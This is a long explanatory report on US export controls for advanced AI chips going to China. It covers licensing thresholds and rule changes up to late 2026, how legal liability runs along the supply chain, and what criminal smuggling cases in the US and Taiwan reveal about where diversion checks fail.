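# AI chip smuggling to China and exporters' responsibility for diversion

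## Which chips are controlled and who sells them

Since October 2022, sellers have needed US government permission to send the most advanced artificial-intelligence chips to China, and for most of that time the government has refused nearly every request. Servers containing these chips have still reached Chinese buyers through companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or place that export law does not allow. Smuggling is deliberate diversion through concealment or false statements. The first sale in the chain can be lawful, so people disagree about how much the firms that make and sell the chips should find out about their buyers.

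The chips at issue are AI accelerators, which do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Training or running a neural network consists mostly of that arithmetic. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the accelerators that most of the industry uses, and AMD is its main American competitor. Both rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their chips. Data centres usually buy accelerators already installed in servers, often eight to a server, from makers such as Super Micro or Dell. Operators then link hundreds or thousands of these servers to train a large model.

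The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS justified the chip controls on the grounds that China could use the computing power to modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations used to design weapons, including nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and run mass surveillance. BIS also cited "military-civil fusion", Beijing's strategy of removing the barriers between civilian and military industry. If that strategy works as intended, selling to a civilian buyer in China gives little assurance about who will end up using the chips.

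A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, covering stated goods, quantities and recipients. BIS decides on applications together with other agencies and announces in advance how it is inclined to decide. A "presumption of denial" means an applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means the application has a real chance. BIS can also blacklist a company by name, as the Commerce Department did in November 2026 to Megaspeed, a Singapore computing firm. No American company may now sell technology to Megaspeed without a licence (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). BIS can impose civil penalties for violations, while criminal cases go to the Justice Department. The agency has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.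 The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short of money.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS sets its chip thresholds using a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It is calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. If the chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing a chip's score merely by quoting its speed in a different format.

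TPP can also be added across chips. The EAR text that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026 required licence applicants to sum the TPP of every chip in an order. To total a mix of hardware, analysts often use the H100-equivalent instead, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100. The figures below are derived from the makers' published specifications, using TPP as the measure.

| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
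|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 1.3 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8,000 |

Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data to work on. The H200 therefore counts as exactly one H100, although its faster memory makes it better for running large models.

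### From the 2022 rule to the H200 licences

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced chips and the computers containing them. The rule applied to chips that met a performance threshold equivalent to 4,800 TPP (total processing performance) and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. They were legal to sell in China and, in BIS's view, nearly as good as the controlled chips for training AI models.

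A year later BIS dropped the connection-speed test. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it separates modern designs from old ones that are merely large. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that buyers could otherwise accumulate enough weaker chips to train a large model. BIS also put a band of mid-range chips under a lighter procedure and extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, partly to make diversion through them harder. The licence requirement also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they were buying, which BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg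 Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the limits. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below the middle band's threshold of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below the band's other threshold of 3.2. Its memory, however, was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, but by August it had agreed to license the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Beijing then kept the H20 out and steered Chinese firms towards Huawei's chips.

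In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Most of it stayed on the books until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

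On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD the MI325X, to China for a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These limits closely fit the chips Trump named. As the table shows, AMD's chip falls just below the TPP limit, and Blackwell exceeds both limits.

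By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, in response to 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD for more than 3.4 million. These figures come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report, as described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, though the Defense Department has identified both as having ties to the Chinese military.

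Despite US approvals, only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that month, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then, China had its own import permit system. When the first deliveries went through in August, most of each company's US allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

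Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same article carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of them as sales to China, or the count may be too high.

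### What may lawfully go to China in December 2026

Chips below the 2023 thresholds need no licence unless BIS has singled them out, as it did the H20, or the buyer is blacklisted or plans a prohibited use. Blackwell chips and any others above the January limits still face a presumption of denial, which means that BIS can legally grant a licence but is unlikely to.

The H200 and its peers fall in between and are subject to strict conditions. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers or use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve them. The seller's total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must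 test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application's description.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. If a reseller in Malaysia wants to send the same H200 to the same company in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security still presumes denial. Even Nvidia cannot use the easier review to ship straight from Taiwan. It has to bring the chip to the United States first, where the government collects the 25 per cent as an import tariff. To tell whether an H200 running in China got there legally, one therefore has to know its route and licence.

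This lawful channel remains formally open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of the older chips needed no further restrictions. But Nvidia has no current plans to use the channel, and buyers cannot get Blackwell chips through it.

### From Nvidia to the data centre

American export law still applies after a chip leaves the United States. The 2010 edition of the EAR in the Code of Federal Regulations already covered "All U.S. origin items wherever located". That phrase alone does not establish whether the EAR covers a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan and that may never have entered the United States. For those chips, BIS uses foreign direct product rules, which bring certain foreign-made goods under the EAR because their makers used American technology, software or tools. The rule for advanced computing chips applies to every destination in the world, and BIS kept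 that scope in November 2026.

The legal duties therefore apply to everyone who passes the chip on, a principle Avellar and Grunewald summarize as "the law follows the goods". In the strict sense, the exporter is whoever sends the chip out of the United States. A re-exporter sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transferor passes it to someone else within a country. All three must obey the EAR, and Avellar and Grunewald, like much of the policy literature, call all of them "exporters".

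Until 19 November 2026, a seller generally needed no licence to sell a Blackwell chip whose stated destination was a data centre in Malaysia, unless it knew that a Chinese-headquartered company was behind the purchase. A new BIS rule now requires a licence for most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore.

Nvidia sells the chip to a large server maker with a plant in California. The chip has not yet been exported from the United States. Nvidia knows the server maker well, but it learns about that company's customers largely from what the company chooses to share.

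The server maker builds the chip into a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore. Now there is an export, and the server maker is normally the exporter. It or its freight forwarder must file the shipment details electronically with the government before the goods leave. BIS and the customs service can read the filing; the public cannot. The server maker sees a purchase order, a delivery address and perhaps a signed statement of who will use the machine and for what. (Had it built the server in Taiwan, it would be a re-exporter, and there would be no American export filing at all.)

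Distributors seldom sell to the final customer. The few large ones, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply many much smaller resellers around the world. A Singapore distributor that ships to a reseller in Malaysia is a re-exporter. It can check the reseller's registration, credit and past orders, but it relies mostly on the reseller for information about the reseller's customer.

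The reseller is the in-country transferor that supplies the server to the data centre. It is the only seller in this chain that deals directly with the end user, the party that will operate the chips. An honest reseller can visit the building. But if the reseller is a shell company, which does little real business and exists to hide who is buying, every document passed back up the chain originates with the people hiding the buyer. If the data centre later ships the server to China, it becomes the re-exporter, and the firms further up the chain may hear nothing about it.

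Many sales involve fewer companies than this, since large customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker. In the longer chains, the companies with the most money and staff for checking are furthest from the end user, and the small firm closest to the end user is the hardest for American authorities to reach. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" of the coming diversion, which legally does not require certainty.

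Servers are often billed to one country and delivered to another. A multinational may run all its purchasing through a single subsidiary for tax, credit or currency reasons. A distributor may buy in Singapore but have the factory deliver directly to the customer, to avoid the extra freight and delay of sending a heavy server through Singapore. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed 18 per cent of revenue to customers billed in Singapore, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent. Sales figures by billing country are therefore poor evidence of smuggling. The practice also helps smugglers, because their orders resemble the many legitimate ones that are billed and delivered to different countries.

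## What counts as diversion and what was lawful

Diversion depends on where the chips end up and who uses them, and it can happen without anybody lying. If a Malaysian reseller sends ten H100 servers to Shenzhen because its staff don't know the American rules on re-exports, that is diversion, even though the staff hid nothing and the server maker's original sale to the reseller was lawful. If the staff had declared the servers as desktop computers, the same shipment would have been smuggling, which requires concealment or false statements.

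Diversion can also happen within one country, as when a company in Singapore transfers its servers to a new user there who needs a licence and has none.

Transshipment means shipping goods to their destination through an intermediate country. Most of it is ordinary trade, such as a server flown to Jakarta by way of Singapore. Smugglers use it because the shipping papers for the first leg may name only the intermediate country.

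Reports on chip smuggling often cover Chinese companies that buy chips under licence, buy them through subsidiaries abroad, or rent chips that somebody else runs abroad. Licensed sales are the easiest to separate from diversion, because the chips are in China lawfully unless the recipient passes them to somebody the licence does not allow. Under the January 2026 policy for the H200 and similar chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires licence applicants to list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is in one of those places. The legality of the other two arrangements depended on rules that even export lawyers found unclear.

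### Chinese companies that buy abroad

The October 2022 controls applied to chips going to China and Macau, so a Chinese company could still open a data centre in Singapore and fill it with chips that it could not import into China. On 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a second test, based on where the buyer had its headquarters. A seller now needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. It includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. BIS explained that without this test, Chinese companies could set up cloud services in other countries and go on training AI models there.

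In the countries that BIS added to the licensing system that year, every buyer needed a licence. BIS applied a presumption of approval to most applications and a presumption of denial to those for Chinese-headquartered buyers. In other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, only Chinese-headquartered buyers needed a licence.

In this second group of countries, the requirement applied when the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were destined for such a company. For chips made outside the United States, BIS specified that the requirement applied whether the Chinese-headquartered company was the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user. A Chinese subsidiary could not avoid the rule by buying through a local distributor.

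### The year of doubt

When BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it moved the headquarters rule for the most powerful chips from a separate section of the EAR into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure whether it had also stopped enforcing the older headquarters rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained.

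BIS had left the headquarters rule for mid-range chips unchanged, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The odd result was that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary clearly needed a licence for a mid-range chip, while lawyers could argue about whether anyone would enforce the requirement for a more advanced Blackwell.

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers still needed a licence for Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere outside the United States. BIS reasoned that it had promised to ignore only the new requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule, and this one dated from 2023. In June, it added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements*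 (2026) that the guidance covered both the chips and the servers and other products containing them.

Accounts of the change differed sharply. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had "been in place since 2023". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said that the Commerce Department had created a gap in the rules in May 2025 and left it open for a year, and that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped as a result.

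BIS has the better legal argument, since a decision not to enforce a regulation does not repeal it. Shortly before the guidance, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also concluded that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress that the non-enforcement policy needed to take effect. But BIS could have mentioned the exception in May 2025, and it took a year to do so. A seller accused over a sale made during that year could reasonably complain about the lack of warning.

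On BIS's reading, chips were diverted if a seller knowingly sold them without a licence to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia during that year. The sale was not smuggling if the paperwork was honest. The distinction matters for any count of illegal chips, because an honestly documented sale would leave no false documents for investigators to find.

BIS lets "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of the chips until further notice, provided they otherwise comply with the EAR. Normally it is illegal to use or service goods if you know they were exported unlawfully, and Baker McKenzie thought the guidance seemed to lift this ban for such operators. BIS has not defined "bona fide", and it did not mention the companies that sold the chips when it granted this relief.

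### Chinese companies that rent

A Chinese company that rents computing power sends data and instructions to a data centre abroad and gets results back, without ever taking possession of a chip. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concluded that, until November 2026, US export controls therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from serving customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a licence. Similarly, BIS did not treat a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export if the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

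BIS warned in a policy statement of 13 May 2025 that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese parties for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

According to an AFP report in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. Malaysia said it was checking the reports. If a Malaysian company owned and ran those chips, the engineers were using a rental service in person, and bringing the data into Malaysia did not divert any chips. If a Chinese company owned the data centre, the headquarters rule applied to the purchase of the chips, whoever later used them.

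The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had noticed the gap by 2023. In the document that introduced the headquarters rule, it asked the public what it should do about customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models, and how a cloud provider could tell what they were doing. Three years later, it began requiring licences for chips in data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) calls this control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which suggests that the existing ones did not go that far. Even so, Morrison Foerster found that BIS had made "contestable assertions" in the same document about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Some owners of those data centres may still have to defend what they did before November.

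### The sale to Indonesia

In mid-2024 Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, negotiated the sale of 32 Nvidia GB200 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. The racks contained about 2,300 Blackwell chips and cost about $100 million. The Wall Street Journal found that Indosat had agreed to buy the racks only after it had a customer for them, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Aivres had helped to bring in INF Tech, according to ZeroHedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, a summary of the Journal's article.

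Other outlets' accounts of the story contradicted each other. PC Gamer ran the headline *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China*. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reported that a company in Jakarta was operating the chips and that INF Tech was renting them, which would mean the chips never went to China. Lawyers said the arrangement was completely legal.

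Their view fits the rules of the time. The rules did not require a licence for every buyer in Indonesia, Indosat was an Indonesian company, and renting out computing power was not an export. The best argument against their view is that the headquarters rule covers chips "for" a Chinese-headquartered company, and in everyday English Indosat bought these racks for INF Tech. But BIS wrote in 2023 that it was aiming at Chinese cloud providers operating abroad, and it asked separately what to do about customers who rent computing power. It would have had little reason to ask if the headquarters rule already covered them.

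Indosat's ownership is a less obvious difficulty. Its joint owners are Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong, and Hong Kong counts as China. The headquarters rule refers to a buyer's "ultimate parent company", and exporters have wondered since 2023 whether a company can have more than one. BIS has never answered. Its May 2026 guidance at one point uses the plural, "ultimate parent companies", which Baker McKenzie thought might prolong the argument. If a joint owner in Hong Kong is enough, Aivres needed a licence to sell to Indosat, whoever Indosat's customer was. If only the controlling owner counts, whether Aivres needed one on this ground depends on how the two companies divide control.

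### Aivres and its Chinese shareholder

PC Gamer, citing the Journal, reported that Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The US government put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. Nvidia is not allowed to supply Inspur, but it was allowed to sell Blackwell chips to Aivres.

It could do so because a sale within California is not an export, and the headquarters rule, as BIS restated it in May 2026, covers only destinations outside the United States. Under that rule, even a wholly Chinese-owned company could buy the chips in California and run them there without a licence.

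The blacklist also has a gap, because it applies only to the companies it names and Aivres is a separate company. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. It soon suspended that rule, and the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Even with the rule in force, a one-third stake would be too small to trigger it unless other blacklisted companies held enough to bring the total to half.

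Aivres has no more freedom to export than Dell or Super Micro. Like them, it has to find out whether a foreign buyer is really a Chinese company, but one of its shareholders, Inspur, would benefit if it checked carelessly. According to the lawyers' account of the Indonesian sale, Aivres broke no law. A shared owner is a reason for Nvidia to ask more questions about where Aivres's servers are going, but it is not evidence of diversion.

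### A Singapore company with a hidden parent

Imagine a company registered in Singapore, with a Singaporean director and an office near the port. It buys 500 servers, installs them in a local data centre and never moves them. Unknown to the seller, a company in Shenzhen owns it through people who hold the shares in their own names. The buyer's ultimate parent is in China, so the purchase needed a licence. Without one the servers have been diverted while standing exactly where the seller delivered them. If the buyer lied about its owners, it is also smuggling, although the seller may have done nothing wrong. (Ownership is also an issue with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS blacklisted in November.)

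Small changes to the facts make the case much harder. If the Shenzhen company owned no shares but lent all the money, chose the managers and took all the computing power, it would be unclear whether it was a "parent". If the owner were instead a Chinese citizen living in Singapore, that person could not be a parent company on the plain words of the rule. When it wrote the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on how to define a headquartered company and on whether sellers could get the information they would need. It would have been better to settle these questions before the rule took effect, but comments were not due until a month after.

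### What the seller can see

The table applies the rules as they stood before 19 November 2026.

| Case | Deciding fact | Licence needed? | Could the seller see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian reseller sends H100s to Shenzhen | Location | Yes | The first delivery, but not later moves |
| Chinese company's subsidiary buys Blackwells in Malaysia | Ownership | Yes, according to BIS | Usually, if the subsidiary is open about it |
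| Indosat buys, INF Tech rents | Use, if Indosat is not Chinese-headquartered | No, according to the lawyers | Yes, if Aivres brought INF Tech in |
| Aivres buys from Nvidia in California | Location | No | Yes |
| Singapore company hides a Chinese parent | Ownership | Yes | Not from the buyer's own papers |

Location is the easiest of these facts to check. A seller can send someone to watch the servers being installed, but that doesn't establish where they will be six months later.

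Checking a buyer's ownership takes more work. Company registers show who legally holds the shares, which is enough to identify an ordinary subsidiary, but they may not show that a shareholder is acting for somebody else. A seller needs other clues to detect that, such as where the money comes from, who negotiates the order and whether a company of that size could plausibly need so many chips. Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centres to look for direct or indirect Chinese control as well as ownership.

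The hardest thing for a seller to find out is normally who will use the chips. The data centre's operator is better placed to know because it invoices the renter, though a renter can hide behind a shell company, as a buyer can. The Indonesian sale was unusual because, if the reports are right, Aivres knew before it shipped any racks that a Shanghai company would use the chips. As the lawyers read the rules of the time, Aivres did not have to act on that knowledge.

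## What the US and Taiwanese criminal cases show

Seven criminal cases, six in the United States and one in Taiwan, contain the most detailed public accounts of how chips reached China or nearly did. Checks failed when sellers vetted buyers, when someone reviewed the paperwork, while the goods were in transit, or when inspectors later visited the site, though in one case a seller's checks worked.

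Most of what prosecutors describe remains unproved. American prosecutors began these cases with either a complaint, which rests on an investigator's sworn statement, or a grand jury indictment. Both require only "probable cause", a far lower standard of proof than a conviction requires. Guilty pleas are stronger evidence. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas trader, and his company Hao Global have pleaded guilty, and so has Willy Sun, a broker in the Super Micro case.

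The amounts in the table measure different things. The Tampa figure is money the defendants received, while the figures for Hao Global, Super Micro and Earthmade are the value of goods (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*).

| Case | Goods | Amount cited | Route | Check that failed | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | A100s, H100s, H200s | $3.89 million | Malaysia, Thailand | Buyer identity | Charges against four people |
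| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | High-end AI chips | One payment of $1 million | Singapore, Malaysia | Paperwork | Two arrests on a complaint |
| Hao Global, Houston | H100s, H200s | $160 million, including attempts | Singapore, Malaysia | Buyer identity, paperwork | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company; two others deny charges |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers ordered | $170 million | Thailand (planned) | None: the order failed | Charges against three people |
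| Super Micro, New York | Servers with H100s, H200s, B200s | $2.5 billion sold; $510 million allegedly diverted in weeks | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Buyer identity, inspection | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers with Nvidia chips | $300 million | Malaysia | Shipment | Owner arrested |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Not given | Not given | Not clear | Nine people indicted |

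Some of these defendants may since have pleaded guilty or gone to trial. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported on 1 December that five American prosecutions had produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but did not say which case the ruling came from.

### Buyers inside the United States

In the Houston case, and apparently in the Tampa case, American companies first sold the chips to other American companies, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no export to review. Whether an order went ahead depended on the seller's judgment of the buyer.

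The Department of Justice alleges that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li worked with two other people to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It says they used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that Ho and Li owned and controlled, as a front. The charges against the four include conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering, according to CyberScoop.

Prosecutors say that 400 A100 chips went to China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Law enforcement stopped 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The A100 is an older chip, and 400 of them have only about as much total processing performance as 126 H100s.

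According to prosecutors, Janford never completed a property deal. Even without tracing its owners, a seller could have found it odd that an estate agency wanted AI chips. But the defendants also placed orders through a second American company, which Fortune (2025) does not name, so some sellers may never have come across Janford.

The Hao Global case is better established because Hsu and the company, which is based in Missouri City, Texas, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. The Department of Justice values the chips involved, including attempted exports, at $160 million. According to Dennis, Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets.

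Two BIS agents described the purchases in sworn statements against other members of the alleged network. They call the buyer "Houston Company-1", but their description fits Hao Global. O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, swore that the buyer purchased at least $60 million of chips from one large American technology company between October 2024 and May 2025. The money came from several companies, some in China. A Hong Kong logistics firm that O'Neill places at the centre of the network sent at least $1.5 million directly and more through front companies.

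The supplier would probably not have seen those transfers. It could have asked how a company with hardly any assets had $60 million to spend, and where it would run the chips. O'Neill does not say whether the supplier asked, and does not accuse it of anything.

The supplier may not have known the delivery address either. In March 2025 the buyer booked a collection from the supplier's distribution centre, and the chips arrived the next day at a warehouse in New York, at the request of a Chinese logistics company. A seller that delivers to a customer's data centre at least finds out whether the data centre exists, but it may learn nothing about the destination if the customer arranges the transport.

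### What the export papers left out

In the Houston case, O'Neill found export filings from March to May 2025 in which a New York shipping company described the goods as adapters. The company stated that no licence was required, left the export classification blank and listed the destination as an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport.

The exporter on these forms was a Colorado company. When agents went to its address, they found a shared office where nobody had heard of it, and they could not identify a valid bank account or any business activity. The contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

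The bill of lading for one shipment in March named the Hong Kong logistics firm as the final recipient. O'Neill believes the shipment contained Nvidia chips. If he is right, the smugglers did not need to hide its Hong Kong destination because they had disguised what the goods were.

Hao Global's supplier had no access to the filings, so it could not have noticed any of this. O'Neill treats the blank classification as a sign of concealment, but the agents' statements don't indicate that the filings alerted BIS or the customs service. The agents describe examining the filings in May, after hearing about a suspicious warehouse.

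The Department of Justice says that ALX Solutions shipped goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received no money from the businesses to which it was supposedly exporting. It says the money came instead from companies in Hong Kong and China, including a single payment of $1 million in January 2024. Agents arrested two Chinese nationals on the complaint, which also alleges that a shipment in December 2024 had a false label.

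ALX was the exporter, so any honest check had to come from someone else. Its bank could see who was paying and its freight forwarders could see where the goods were going, but neither would ordinarily have known both.

Earthmade Computer, another Californian company, became the subject of a criminal case on 1 October 2026. Federal authorities arrested its owner and accused him of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Dennis names him as Greg Lui, gives the route as Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur to China, and says $176 million moved by wire transfer.

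If that account is correct, the servers went to Malaysia first. A delivery receipt from Kuala Lumpur would have been genuine, but it would not have shown an inspector where the servers were flown next. EconoTimes describes the same weakness in a Los Angeles case it does not name. The papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid because, prosecutors said, neither required a licence at the time.

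### The warehouse in New Jersey

Agents interrupted one of the Houston network's shipments in May 2025, before it left the country. They had received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse and interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased it. This company took its instructions from the Chinese logistics firm. The orders gave the number of pallets, their weight and their size, but omitted the usual description of the contents.

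The representative had nevertheless seen Nvidia markings on the goods. Trucks took every shipment from the warehouse to the same New York shipping company, whose employees told agents they had been exporting "adapters" to Canada. By these accounts, none of these people both recognised the chips and handled the export papers.

An undercover agent visited on 12 May and watched two workers cover the Nvidia labels with labels for a brand that does not appear to exist. BIS removed the goods the next day. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) values them at about $30.3 million. They included 91 boards designed to hold eight H200s each (728 chips if all were full), 20 boards of A100s and 31 servers.

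Members of the network thought that the undercover agent had stolen the shipment, and Fox swore that they paid $1 million to get it back. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and called diversion "a recipe for failure". The lack of support did not deter these buyers, who were willing to pay again for the same chips.

Fox's statement led to a charge against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia information-technology company whose parent company is in Beijing. According to Fox, Yuan sent employees to check the goods before the payment and later discussed giving BIS a false account of who the customer was. Yuan is charged with conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, an offense with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

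O'Neill's statement supports a smuggling conspiracy charge against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired the workers who changed the labels. Yuan and Gong have both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Hsu's guilty plea does not settle the case against either of them.

On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump agreed to let China buy the same model as many of the chips involved, as The Wire China pointed out. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to produce unpublished White House communications about the policy. He withdrew the demand in June 2026, in an order that also delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The June order concerned what prosecutors had to disclose and did not exclude any evidence, so it does not match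 the ruling that EconoTimes mentioned.

The policy change also does not make the earlier exports lawful. Exporting an H200 to China still requires a licence, and Fox swore that no known member of the network had one or had applied for one.

### An order for 750 servers that failed

Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy about as much as Hao Global did but got nothing. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, they sought controlled chips from a California hardware company and planned to send them to China through Thailand.

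Gerut reports from court records that in October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that would have needed a licence to go to China. The paperwork named buyers in Thailand and included false certificates about who would use the servers. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. The group then tried to order 500 more servers, but that deal also failed.

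If prosecutors have read the three men's messages correctly, the men thought carefully about how to answer the seller's questions. They discussed how to convince compliance staff that the end users were in Thailand. When Kelly drafted a pitch to possible partners in March 2024, Zheng told him to delete every reference to China because it would attract the US government's attention. In an exchange about another company's convincing website and financial records, English allegedly said he had faked such things weeks earlier.

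The public accounts do not identify which control caught the order. A buyer who can forge financial records will often get past a seller that only collects documents. This seller may have spotted a bad forgery or found something that the documents could not explain, such as a Thai buyer with no space for 750 servers.

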